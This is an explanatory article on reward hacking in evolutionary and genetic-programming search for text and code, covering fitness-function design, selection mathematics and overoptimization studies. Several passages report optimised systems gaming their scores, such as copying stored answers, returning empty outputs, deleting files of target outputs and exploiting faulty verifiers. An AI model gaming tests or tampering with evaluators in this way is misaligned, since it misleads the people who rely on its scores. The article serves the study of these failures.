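# How evolutionary and genetic-programming systems exploit fitness functions for natural-language tasks

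## Evolutionary search and the scoring of text

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure modelled loosely on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each one a numerical score using a rule called the fitness function, and builds the next population from altered copies of the high scorers. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming. Engineers have used both for decades to design things like circuits and robot controllers, and researchers now also use them to search for prompts, text-processing programs and pieces of writing.

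An evolutionary algorithm selects outputs by their score alone, whether or not they do the task the designer had in mind. If a useless output scores well, the algorithm keeps and reproduces it just as it would a good one. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to prevent in language tasks because nobody has a formula for whether a translation is faithful or a summary is fair.

### One generation, step by step

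In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution needs only replication, variation and competition, in any medium. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure in memory, and variation means randomly changing parts of the copy. An engineer usually creates the competition by supplying a fitness function.

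Suppose the target is "the cat sat", which has eleven characters including spaces. The fitness function counts the positions at which a string has the right character, and the population holds four strings.

| String | Characters in the right place |
|---|---|
| she bat mat | 8 |
| tha cot sip | 7 |
| xqe czt wak | 6 |
| ghr plm sot | 5 |

Scoring produces the right-hand column. In this example, selection then keeps the top two strings and discards the others. Many real algorithms instead select at random, with higher scores given better odds, so a weak candidate sometimes survives. The next step, variation, uses crossover and mutation to make new strings. Crossover joins parts of two parents. The first five characters of "tha cot sip" and the last six of "she bat mat" make "tha cat mat", which scores 9. Mutation changes a character at random, and might turn "she bat mat" into "she bqt mat",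 which scores only 7. These two children replace the discarded strings. The best score has risen from 8 to 9 and the average from 6.5 to 7.75, although nothing in the procedure identified which letters were wrong. Enough repetitions will bring the population to the target.

The same fitness function gives "a cat sat" a score of 0, even though it is good English and means nearly the same as the target, because the shorter first word shifts every later character out of place. It gives "tha cat mat", which is not English, a score of 9. This doesn't matter in the toy problem, where the whole task is to match the string. On a real language task, the designer doesn't have the one right string, since there would then be nothing to search for, and has to score candidates by a proxy.

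### Programs, prompts and text written by a model

Random character changes work badly on code because altering one symbol often completely changes what the program does. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced random mutation with a diff model, an existing kind of language model that learns to write edits from examples on the code-sharing site GitHub. The algorithm gives the model a program and a short instruction, such as to make a small change to a named function, and the model writes the edit.

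To compare random mutation with mutation by a language model, Lehman and colleagues took a small function that should add four input bits and return the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single mutation. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and none of 100,000 trials fixed all five. The language model, which had only 300 million parameters, was able to fix all five. Introducing a different type of bug lowered its success rate more than increasing the number of bugs did.

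In LLM-driven evolution, a large language model writes the variations used in an evolutionary search. Well-known implementations include Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the open-source OpenEvolve. The bug experiment is relevant to reward hacking as well as repair, because a shortcut (a way of scoring well without doing the task) may also need several coordinated changes. Random edits are unlikely to produce a program that finds a file of expected answers, opens it and copies from it, unless each partial step happens to raise the score. A model that has learned from a great deal of code can write the whole program at once. Older genetic programming systems found shortcuts without a language model, though, as several cases from automated program repair show.

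Programs also differ from strings such as "tha cat mat" in that they run. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that a candidate program can act on the computing environment in which it is evaluated, and so can sometimes influence its own score. Prompts differ from both because the algorithm scores them indirectly, by giving the prompt to a language model and scoring the response. A prompt may therefore score well because it elicits better answers, or because it elicits answers with some quirk that the fitness function happens to favour.

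Evolution is one of a family of non-gradient searches. Neural network training usually relies on the gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each parameter, which shows the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Text is made of discrete words, so most text scores have no usable derivative, and a non-gradient search uses only the scores themselves. Random search draws candidates independently and keeps the best. Best-of-n sampling has a language model generate n responses to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Simulated annealing repeatedly alters a single candidate and accepts some changes that worsen its score, but fewer as the run goes on. Quality-diversity search fills an archive with the best candidate of each of many kinds, such as the best quiz question for every combination of subject and difficulty. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites.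 A fault in the fitness function can lead any of these methods to poor results.

### How a piece of text gets a number

The crudest score is exact match, which gives 1 if the output is identical to a stored answer and 0 otherwise. If the stored answer is "Paris", the output "It's Paris" gets 0. Exact match suits questions with one short answer, but it gives a search little guidance because a near miss and gibberish both score 0.

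Edit distance is more forgiving. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference. The distance from "not guilty" is 1 to "now guilty" and 9 to "innocent".

Word-sequence overlap compares words instead of characters. BLEU, a metric for machine translation, takes the fraction pₙ of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference translation, for n from one to four, and combines the four fractions:

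BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which drops below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. For example, suppose the reference is "the minister did not resign over the budget vote" and the output is "the minister did resign over the budget vote". All eight words of the output occur in the reference, as do six of its seven word pairs, four of its six triples and two of its five quadruples. The brevity penalty is about 0.88, and BLEU comes to about 0.61 out of 1 for a sentence with the opposite meaning. A fair paraphrase, "she stayed in office after the budget vote", shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so plain BLEU gives it 0. BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, where a single sentence like that has little effect on the score, but leaving out "not" still lowers the score only slightly, however large the test set. ROUGE, a family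 of metrics common in work on summaries, in its best-known form instead measures the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the output. By that measure, the output without "not" scores eight out of nine.

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. COMET, a metric for translation, takes the source sentence and the output, usually with a reference, and returns a number. Such a network may well rate the paraphrase above the literal output. Classifiers can fill the same role. Rainbow Teaming is an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, and one of its researchers told Dharna and colleagues that its first fitness function was a classifier's probability that the response was unsafe.

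To use a language model as a judge, the designer writes instructions instead of training a special network. The designer might ask the judge which of two summaries is more accurate, or have it assign labels. In ACES, an evolutionary generator of programming puzzles, a second model reads each puzzle and lists the skills needed to solve it.

Each of these scores is a proxy for what the user wants, such as a faithful translation. Exact match, edit distance and overlap measure similarity to a reference text. A learned metric reflects which outputs people rated highly, and a judge's verdict depends on what that particular model detects in the text. Lehman and colleagues observe that experimenters often overestimate how well a quantitative measure captures the qualitative success they want, and that fitness functions tend to leave out what experts take for granted. For example, an editor would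 probably not think to specify that a summary must be shorter than the article.

Even with perfect labels, a gap remains between the metric and the goal. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, notes that accuracy on a labelled training set is nearly always a proxy for some further purpose, and that it ignores, among other things, the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Metrics can still rank ordinary translations quite sensibly, because ordinary translators are not trying to score well on them.

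### What counts as reward hacking

Lehman defines reward hacking in evolutionary computation as the case where optimization uncovers "unexpected ways to maximize the fitness function without achieving the desired objective". Despite the word "hacking", this definition doesn't require intent. Random variation produces a candidate, and selection keeps it because it scores well.

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, from 1994, are the standard illustration, though they don't involve language. Sims evolved simulated bodies made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. To get them to move over land, he measured fitness as average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned their potential energy into speed, and some creatures somersaulted to keep moving. Lehman and colleagues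 recount that the remedy was to let each creature settle at the start of the simulation, so that it lost its stored energy before its movement was measured.

A different kind of fault appeared when Sims turned to swimming. His simulator calculated motion by a simple approximation whose errors grew when body parts moved fast, and creatures that twitched small parts quickly gained energy from those errors. The two episodes fit a distinction that Dharna and colleagues draw. In one kind of reward hacking, the measure itself is flawed, as it was when falling counted as locomotion, and the remedy is to change what earns reward. In the other, the measure may be reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets a candidate bypass the challenge, so the environment needs repair. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, but the distinction also applies to text. An evolved translation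 that gains BLEU points while losing the meaning exploits the measure, whereas a program that tampers with the file of correct answers exploits the environment.

Reward hacking differs from a negative side effect, which Lehman describes as collateral damage done while the system achieves its goal. Suppose a designer evolves a program to summarise medical letters. If its summaries are accurate but include patients' home addresses, that is a side effect, and the fitness function lacks a penalty for it. The program is reward hacking if it returns the letter unchanged and scores well because the letter contains all the words in the reference summary. In that case, the fitness function has failed to specify summarising.

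Some surprising solutions are legitimate, and Lehman and colleagues keep a separate category for those that exceed what the experimenters expected. One of their cases shows how hard it can be to tell a legitimate solution from an exploit. Babak Hodjat was testing a distributed evolution platform on a problem that involves selectively forwarding an input signal, and the system produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected an exploit and ran one of these solutions on every possible input, expecting to find a bug in the fitness calculation. The solution passed every case. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them. The experimenters could confirm that it was legitimate by testing every input because the problem had a finite list of them, which is seldom true of a language task.

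### Where the recorded cases come from

Much of what researchers know about these failures comes from two collections of anecdotes. For the 2018 collection, the organisers sent a call to mailing lists for digital-evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Only two of the four categories cover reward hacks, in the form of misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs; the other two cover welcome surprises and resemblances to biology. None of the cases involves natural-language text. The closest are those in which genetic programming repaired, or only appeared to repair, faulty software.

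*AI Finds A Way*, the August 2026 sequel, covers machine learning in general. It contains 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers, of which 16 are newly documented and ten come from interviews, blog posts and publications. A large share concern reinforcement learning in games and simulators, where a single agent learns by trial and error. Only a few combine evolutionary search with language models: ACES, Rainbow Teaming, and FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites programs that try to solve mathematical problems.

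A first-hand account from the person who ran the experiment is good evidence that a failure can happen, and it often includes the mechanism and the repair that worked, but it can't show how often such failures occur. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and approached some researchers they already knew to have one. People don't respond to such a request with runs that went as planned, so the stories can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The 2018 organisers describe their selection as a "greatest hits" collection, which probably favours spectacular failures over dull ones.

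On the other hand, Lehman points out that reward hacking may be more common than people realize, because it mostly turns up while an experimenter is still adjusting the set-up, looks like the experimenter's own mistake, and often never reaches the published paper. Lehman and colleagues think that researchers in digital evolution are probably most often surprised because they selected for something other than what they intended. This opinion deserves some weight because they have watched many runs, but they did not count cases. They suggest surveying practitioners to find out how often surprises occur, but add that the results would depend on what researchers chose to report about themselves.

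## How strongly selection rewards errors in the score

Anecdotes can't give a failure rate, but some fairly simple mathematics shows how hard selection pushes towards the mistakes in a score. Write a candidate's score F as its true quality Q plus an error E:

F = Q + E

For a translation, Q might be the rating a careful bilingual reader would give, and E the metric's score minus that rating. Selection depends only on the sum of Q and E, so a positive error helps a candidate as much as an equal increase in quality.

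### How much of a selected gain is real

Suppose that Q and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean zero. What quality should the designer expect in a candidate that scored f? Take a constant b and look at Q − bF, the part of quality that remains after subtracting a fixed share of the score. Because Q and E are independent,

cov(Q − bF, F) = var(Q) − b(var(Q) + var(E))

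This covariance is zero when b = var(Q)/(var(Q) + var(E)). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so with this value of b the score carries no information about the remainder, which averages zero. The expected quality is therefore just bf. Writing E[Q | F = f] for the average quality of candidates that score f (this E means an expectation, not the error),

E[Q | F = f] = f · var(Q)/(var(Q) + var(E))

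If quality and error have equal variances, half of the gain in score from selection is real. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, and so four times the variance, only a fifth of the gain is real. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the designer keeps the best of 1,000 candidates. On average, the winner will have a score of about 4.6 and a quality of about 2.3. Selecting on an error-free score would have given a quality of about 3.2.

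Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to describe the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In this form, expected quality is lower than the score indicates but still rises with it, so harder selection never makes the expected result worse.

The effect of a scoring error also depends on whether offspring inherit it. If the error is noise that changes with each evaluation, as when a judge model gives different answers to the same question, offspring don't inherit it, and scoring the winner again will expose it. But when a metric overrates some feature of the text, such as long sentences, offspring inherit the error along with the text's quality, and scoring them again gives the same inflated number.

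A score can rise without any real improvement at the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a mutated prompt used a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the rate at which the judge accepted the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

### When a few errors are very large

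The formula depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so occasional values are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse what happens to the candidates that score above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of the selected candidates also rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the selected candidates instead tends to that of the whole unselected population.

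A candidate can get a very high score because it is exceptionally good or because the score contains a very large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, very large errors are so much more common than exceptional quality that nearly all the top-scoring candidates owe their scores to error, and their quality is like that of candidates picked at random.

Both results assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice. In text tasks, the dependence may well make matters worse, because a program that copies stored answers leaves out the part that would have solved the problem. Their measurements are more encouraging. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model (a network trained to predict which response people prefer). The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors.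 Ordinary samples give little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences and found only small gains.

Most scores for text also have a ceiling, such as 1 for exact match, so they can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic result. A rare error can still cause trouble if it is large compared with ordinary differences in quality. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the score equals quality for 999 candidates in every 1,000. The other uses a shortcut that adds 10 points to its score without changing its quality. The designer draws some number of candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

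| Candidates drawn | Chance that at least one has the shortcut | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

Searching more candidates improves quality until the search is likely to find the shortcut, and then reduces it. Quality recovers slightly at 10,000 candidates because about ten of them have the shortcut, and the score ranks those ten correctly against each other. Real shortcuts often allow less recovery, because when candidates copy an answer from a file, their scores don't reflect their skill.

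Stopping at around 100 draws would have been the best policy here. Lehman mentions that evolutionary computation could limit side effects by borrowing from satisficing algorithms, which accept a good enough solution instead of pushing for the maximum. The winning score rises all the way down this table, so the designer can tell where to stop only by using a held-out metric, a measure of quality that the search never optimises.

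### How one shortcut takes over a population

The draws in the table were independent, but an evolutionary algorithm also copies what it finds, so it needs to find a shortcut only once. A common selection rule, the tournament of two, picks two candidates at random, copies the higher scorer into the next generation, and repeats until the new generation is full. A candidate without the best-scoring shortcut can win only if its opponent lacks the shortcut too. If a share u of the population lacks it, and we assume exact copying and ignore random variation in which candidates are drawn, the share in the next generation is u², and after t generations it is u raised to the power 2ᵗ.

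Starting with one carrier in 1,000, u is 0.999, and the shortcut spreads like this:

| Generation | Share with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 11 | 87% |
| 13 | over 99.9% |

A designer who looks at a few random candidates in generation 5 will probably see nothing wrong, yet a shortcut can spread from 23% to 87% of the population in three generations. Tournament selection only compares ranks, so a shortcut worth an extra 0.001 spreads as fast as one worth 10 points. Under selection in proportion to score, by contrast, a candidate that scores 1% above the rest leaves only about 1% more copies per generation and takes about 70 generations to double its share.

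Luck matters most at the start, when few individuals carry the shortcut. In a population of 1,000, a single carrier enters two tournaments on average, but about 14% of the time it enters none and leaves no copies. Its line dies out early in about 20% of runs, though a shortcut that mutation can easily produce will arise again.

Mutation also breaks the shortcut in some copies. If each copy loses it with probability m, and no new carriers arise, the shortcut's share settles at (1 − 2m)/(1 − m) instead of 100%. That is about 89% if one copy in ten breaks, and zero if half of them do. Short, robust shortcuts therefore reach the largest share. Since mutation can produce the same shortcut again, removing flagged candidates from the parent pool may not eliminate it permanently.

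Methods that preserve diversity limit which candidates compete with each other. In the archive of a quality-diversity search, a new candidate competes only with the current holder of its own cell. A shortcut that works only for geography quiz questions will therefore stay among those questions, but one that works with any text, such as a closing sentence that raises a judge's rating, can spread through the whole archive as candidates that carry it mutate from one kind of text into another. Dividing the population into islands that seldom exchange candidates also delays the spread of a shortcut. The delay is useful because some candidates without the shortcut remain when the designer repairs the score.

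*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a measured takeover in reinforcement learning rather than evolution. Its experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score above the group's average. The automatic verifier accepted some wrong answers, and the model was already producing many of these at the start. After 20 rounds and only 320 sampled responses, the verifier's acceptance rate on test problems had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted responses that were hacked rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and all five repetitions changed in the same directions. GRPO doesn't copy candidates, so the squaring rule doesn't apply to it, but the outcome is much the same.

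### Why a search often reaches the shortcut first

A shortcut that takes over the population early in a run can end the search for a real solution, so it matters which one appears first. There are good reasons to expect the shortcut to appear first, but they are based on how search works rather than on counts of actual runs.

Shortcuts can be shorter programs than real solutions, which makes them easier to find by chance. In a language with 20 instructions, a particular sequence of two instructions appears about once in 400 random attempts, and a particular sequence of six about once in 64 million. Many different programs may solve the same problem, so the real odds are better, but a program that prints its input will still tend to appear long before one that parses the input, reorders it and prints the result.

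Partial credit can also lead the search to a shortcut. All-or-nothing scores such as exact match give a search little guidance, so designers often give credit for near misses. A program that returns its input unchanged may earn enough partial credit to be a local optimum, where every small edit lowers the score. Reaching a real solution then requires passing through lower-scoring candidates, which selection discards.

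Search without gradients can also exploit faults that gradient-based training would have trouble finding. If the score is flat and then jumps from 0.3 to 1 after one particular edit, the gradient doesn't point toward that edit, but evolution only has to try it once and record the new score. Evolution can exploit crashes in the same way. If an evaluator averages a program's results over only the test cases that returned an answer, a program that crashes on every difficult case will get a better average than one that attempts them all, and there is no gradual path from one to the other.

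When a language model writes the candidates, an exploit's length matters less than how likely the model is to write it. Wahi observes that the chance of finding a rare exploit by sampling depends on its probability under the original model and the number of samples. A long exploit may therefore appear early if the model writes it readily. Screening the set-up in advance helps only partly. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), reward hacks remained common among AlphaEvolve users even though a critique agent had checked their experiments for known hacks.

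### Measuring how far a search has gone

Comparing searches requires a common measure of how strongly each one has optimised. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a model's output distribution after optimisation and its distribution before. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Its unit is the nat when the formula uses natural logarithms.

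Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula for this. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible outputs that score below a given one. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected outputs, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

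KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. The true value is lower if some outputs tie, so Wahi treats the formula as an upper bound.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues used this measure to trace how quality changes as optimisation continues. They couldn't afford to ask people about every output, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-type models against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

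best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement, β is the strength of the decline, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Larger proxies and more training labels gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons were hardly better than chance.

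Independent normal errors can't produce the falling part of the curve. As Gao and colleagues say, either the errors have some other distribution or something worse than noise is causing the fall. The example with the rare 10-point shortcut shows one way the curve can rise and then fall.

Their results also show why divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same deterioration. When the results were plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A search can move a model a long way without affecting either score, or a very short way and reach an error in the proxy. Wahi argues more generally that distance alone can't rank methods by vulnerability, since an exploit may lie close to the starting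 point. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a model's scores are heavy-tailed, some altered version of it has an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, because it very occasionally produces an extremely overrated output.

Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate proxy model, when GPT-4's choices stand in for the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data for the proxy. If people have supplied M comparisons and the search may spend a divergence of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

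√min(log M, K)

The proof assumes a simplified model in which the qualities of responses are independent and normally distributed. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law reportedly explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Under this law, once the data limit the gain from evolving text against a learned metric, doubling that gain means multiplying log M by four, so a designer who had 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. K for best-of-n sampling is roughly log n, so in Aouad and colleagues' model, drawing many more candidates than there are relevant comparisons can't raise the achievable gain and only gives the search more chances to find errors in the score.

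### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

None of these experiments used evolution. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, and claims that evolution strategies, one form of evolution, are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies search over a model's numerical weights instead of over texts or programs. In each iteration, Qiu and colleagues made 30 copies of a language model, added different random noise to the weights of each, and scored the copies. Using only these scores, they then shifted the original model's weights in an average of the noise directions, weighting each direction by how well its copy had done.

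They looked for reward hacking by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers. Each question had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour, and the reward was

R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|

The reward ignored correctness, so any three characters would score as high as "Red". Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times for 1,000 iterations. They trained the reinforcement-learning models with GRPO, penalizing some for diverging from the original model, and used no penalty with evolution strategies.

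| Method | Penalty on divergence | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, smaller noise | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, larger noise | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. Evolution strategies never did, although they earned similar or higher rewards. The means exclude models that hacked the reward, and Qiu and colleagues say only that hacking happened "sometimes", so the figures don't give a rate. Four runs per setting on one task with one model are also weak evidence for a general claim.

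They attribute this to evolution strategies optimising a whole neighbourhood of models. A set of weights that produces a hack may score well, but its randomly altered neighbours usually won't, and the update depends on the neighbours' average score. They also suggest that reinforcement learning, which samples at every token, has more chances to find a single symbol that exploits the reward. They call their wider account of why the two methods differ a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

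Even if they are right, the protection would cover only hacks that small changes to the model would break. If a reward favours long answers, most neighbours of a long-winded model will be long-winded too, so averaging over them would not remove the advantage. The protection also wouldn't carry over to the evolution of prompts, programs or texts, where the usual algorithm copies individual high scorers instead of averaging over a neighbourhood.

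Later studies have cast doubt on the related claim that evolution strategies leave the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that models trained this way lost much of their earlier ability, and that their weights changed by orders of magnitude more than under GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the tasks, but evolution strategies changed the weights about 90 to 100 times as much. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. Drift on tasks the model wasn't currently training on averaged 0.53 times the drift on the current task for evolution strategies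 and 0.23 times for GRPO, with large differences between runs. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the low divergence Qiu and colleagues saw is not universal. Neither study measured reward hacking, and no one seems to have published a direct repeat of the conciseness experiment.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, such as regulations with a scoring rubric attached, and tested whether a model trained to score well would find loopholes in the rules. They used an evolutionary search over text, EvoPrompt, only as a baseline, and allowed it the same number of attempts as reinforcement learning. In EvoPrompt, a language model performs the crossover and mutation, and no weights change.

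On systems modelled on real regulations, EvoPrompt found 53% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed, against 61% for reinforcement learning. On two sets of artificial systems with planted loopholes, it matched reinforcement learning in one (both about 52%) and beat it in the other (59% to 52%). A language model rated EvoPrompt's strategies as less specific and less feasible than those from reinforcement learning in all three sets. It also rated them as more severe, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented detail. EvoPrompt's loopholes also tended to stop working sooner as the rules were tightened. On this evidence, evolving text is not a safe alternative to training weights, because it found loopholes at broadly similar rates, although more of its proposals would probably not have worked.

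## What an unchanged, empty or constant output scores

Many of the first shortcuts a search finds are to return the input unchanged, return nothing, or return the same text every time. A designer can find these shortcuts before the search does by writing such outputs by hand, scoring them with the fitness function, and comparing their scores with that of a good human answer. This takes a few minutes, and on some standard language tasks it shows that copying the input scores higher than trained systems do.

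### Why copying is hard to improve on

Suppose a designer wants to evolve a program that corrects grammar. One test case has the input "She go to school every day" and the target "She goes to school every day". The program has to insert two letters, so the edit distance d between input and target is 2. The designer turns distance into a score by dividing it by the length of the target, which is 28 characters, and subtracting the result from 1:

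F = 1 − d(output, target)/28

A program that returns its input unchanged scores 1 − 2/28, or 0.93, without correcting anything.

That high starting score matters only if partly correct programs fail to beat it. On this sentence, a program that adds "s" to the second word beats it, because "She gos to school every day" is one edit from the target and scores 0.96. But a grammar corrector also has to leave correct sentences alone, so the designer adds four, each 28 characters long: "They walk to school together", "We have lunch at one o'clock", "I read the paper after lunch" and "You speak very good Japanese". That program moves the first sentence one edit closer to its target and each of the other four one edit further away.

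| Program | Total edits from the five targets | Average score | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the input | 2 | 0.986 | 4 |
| Add "s" to the second word | 5 | 0.964 | 0 |
| Add "es" to the second word | 8 | 0.943 | 1 |
| Add "es" to the second word if the first is "She" | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Return nothing | 140 | 0 | 0 |

Copying scores better than both crude rules, so selection tends to discard the rules before mutation can add the missing condition. Switching to exact match doesn't help, because copying gets four of the five sentences right and the "s" rule gets none. If only one sentence in the test set were already correct, the "s" rule would tie with copying on edit distance, but each additional correct sentence would put it further behind. Most sentences in ordinary text are correct, so a realistic test set makes the problem worse.

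Copying is therefore a local optimum, but the search can escape it through changes that don't affect the output. Mutation could first add a test for the word "She" that does nothing, and later put the "es" inside that test. The first step doesn't raise the score, so it survives only by luck, and a penalty on program length would count against it. A language model could make both changes at once, so the local optimum is probably hardest to escape with random edits.

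### Programs that copy before they have evolved

Some designs let a program copy its input without any instructions to do so. If the system writes the input into a block of memory, runs the candidate program, and then reads the output from the same block, an empty program returns the input. So does a program that stops at its first instruction or only alters other parts of memory. If a tenth of the first population copies in this way, and nothing else scores as well, tournaments of two will raise that share to about 97% in five generations.

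A practitioner who posts on Hacker News as bob1029 describes a system in which a program might score by returning its input unchanged. The system evolves programs that turn one sequence of raw bytes into another, without dividing the text into words. It copies the input into the program's data region, runs the program, and copies the output from that region. Mutation inserts and removes random instructions, so programs can shrink as well as grow. If the output is read from the addresses where the input was written, a program that does nothing would return its input. This can earn partial credit in translation, because names and numbers often stay the same. bob1029 doesn't specify which addresses the output comes from or mention any evolved program that copies, so this is a possibility to check rather than a recorded failure. bob1029 also suggests that the smallest program able to translate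 natural language may be much smaller than people expect, but concedes that about a year of work has produced no proof that the approach is viable.

If the designer reads the output from a separate region that starts blank, an empty program returns nothing instead of the input, and a program has to move the text to copy it. When a language model writes the mutations, the search may begin from a stub, a placeholder function for the model to fill in. Similarly, if the stub returns its argument, the search starts from the score for copying.

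Language models also produce copies, independently of the memory layout. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* (Niu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) observes that sequence-to-sequence models such as BART tend to reproduce their input because they give its words very high probabilities. *Simple and Effective Text Simplification* notes that earlier systems that treated simplification as a kind of translation also often left the source sentence unchanged. If a search uses models like these to write its candidates, the first generation will probably contain many copies.

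### Empty and constant outputs

GenProg is a genetic-programming system that repairs faulty software, and its fitness function counts how many tests a candidate passes. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted, instead of repairing the sorting.

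The tests correctly checked that the output was in order, meaning that no number was larger than the one after it, but they checked nothing else. An empty list passes because it has no numbers to be out of order, and [5] and [7, 7, 7] would pass too, whatever the input. Sorting also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, which a human programmer would take for granted. That requirement alone wouldn't be enough either, because [3, 1, 2] returned unchanged would meet it. Together, the two requirements exclude both the empty list and the unsorted copy.

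An empty text satisfies a fitness function that consists only of prohibitions, because it contains no grammatical errors, no rare words, no sentence over 15 words and no claim that the source doesn't support. A requirement to preserve something, such as every fact in the source, rules out the empty text but not an unchanged copy of the source. A fitness function for text simplification therefore needs at least one requirement that a text can meet only if it contains the source's meaning, and another that the source itself doesn't meet.

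The code that calculates the score also matters. The fraction of an output's words that are correct is zero divided by zero when the output has no words, and a programmer who chose to return 1 in that case has given the empty text full marks. Limits on resources can reward inactivity as well. When another project capped the processor time that a candidate could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program does no computation. (GenProg also once earned perfect scores by deleting the files of target outputs, which is a problem with access to the evaluator.)

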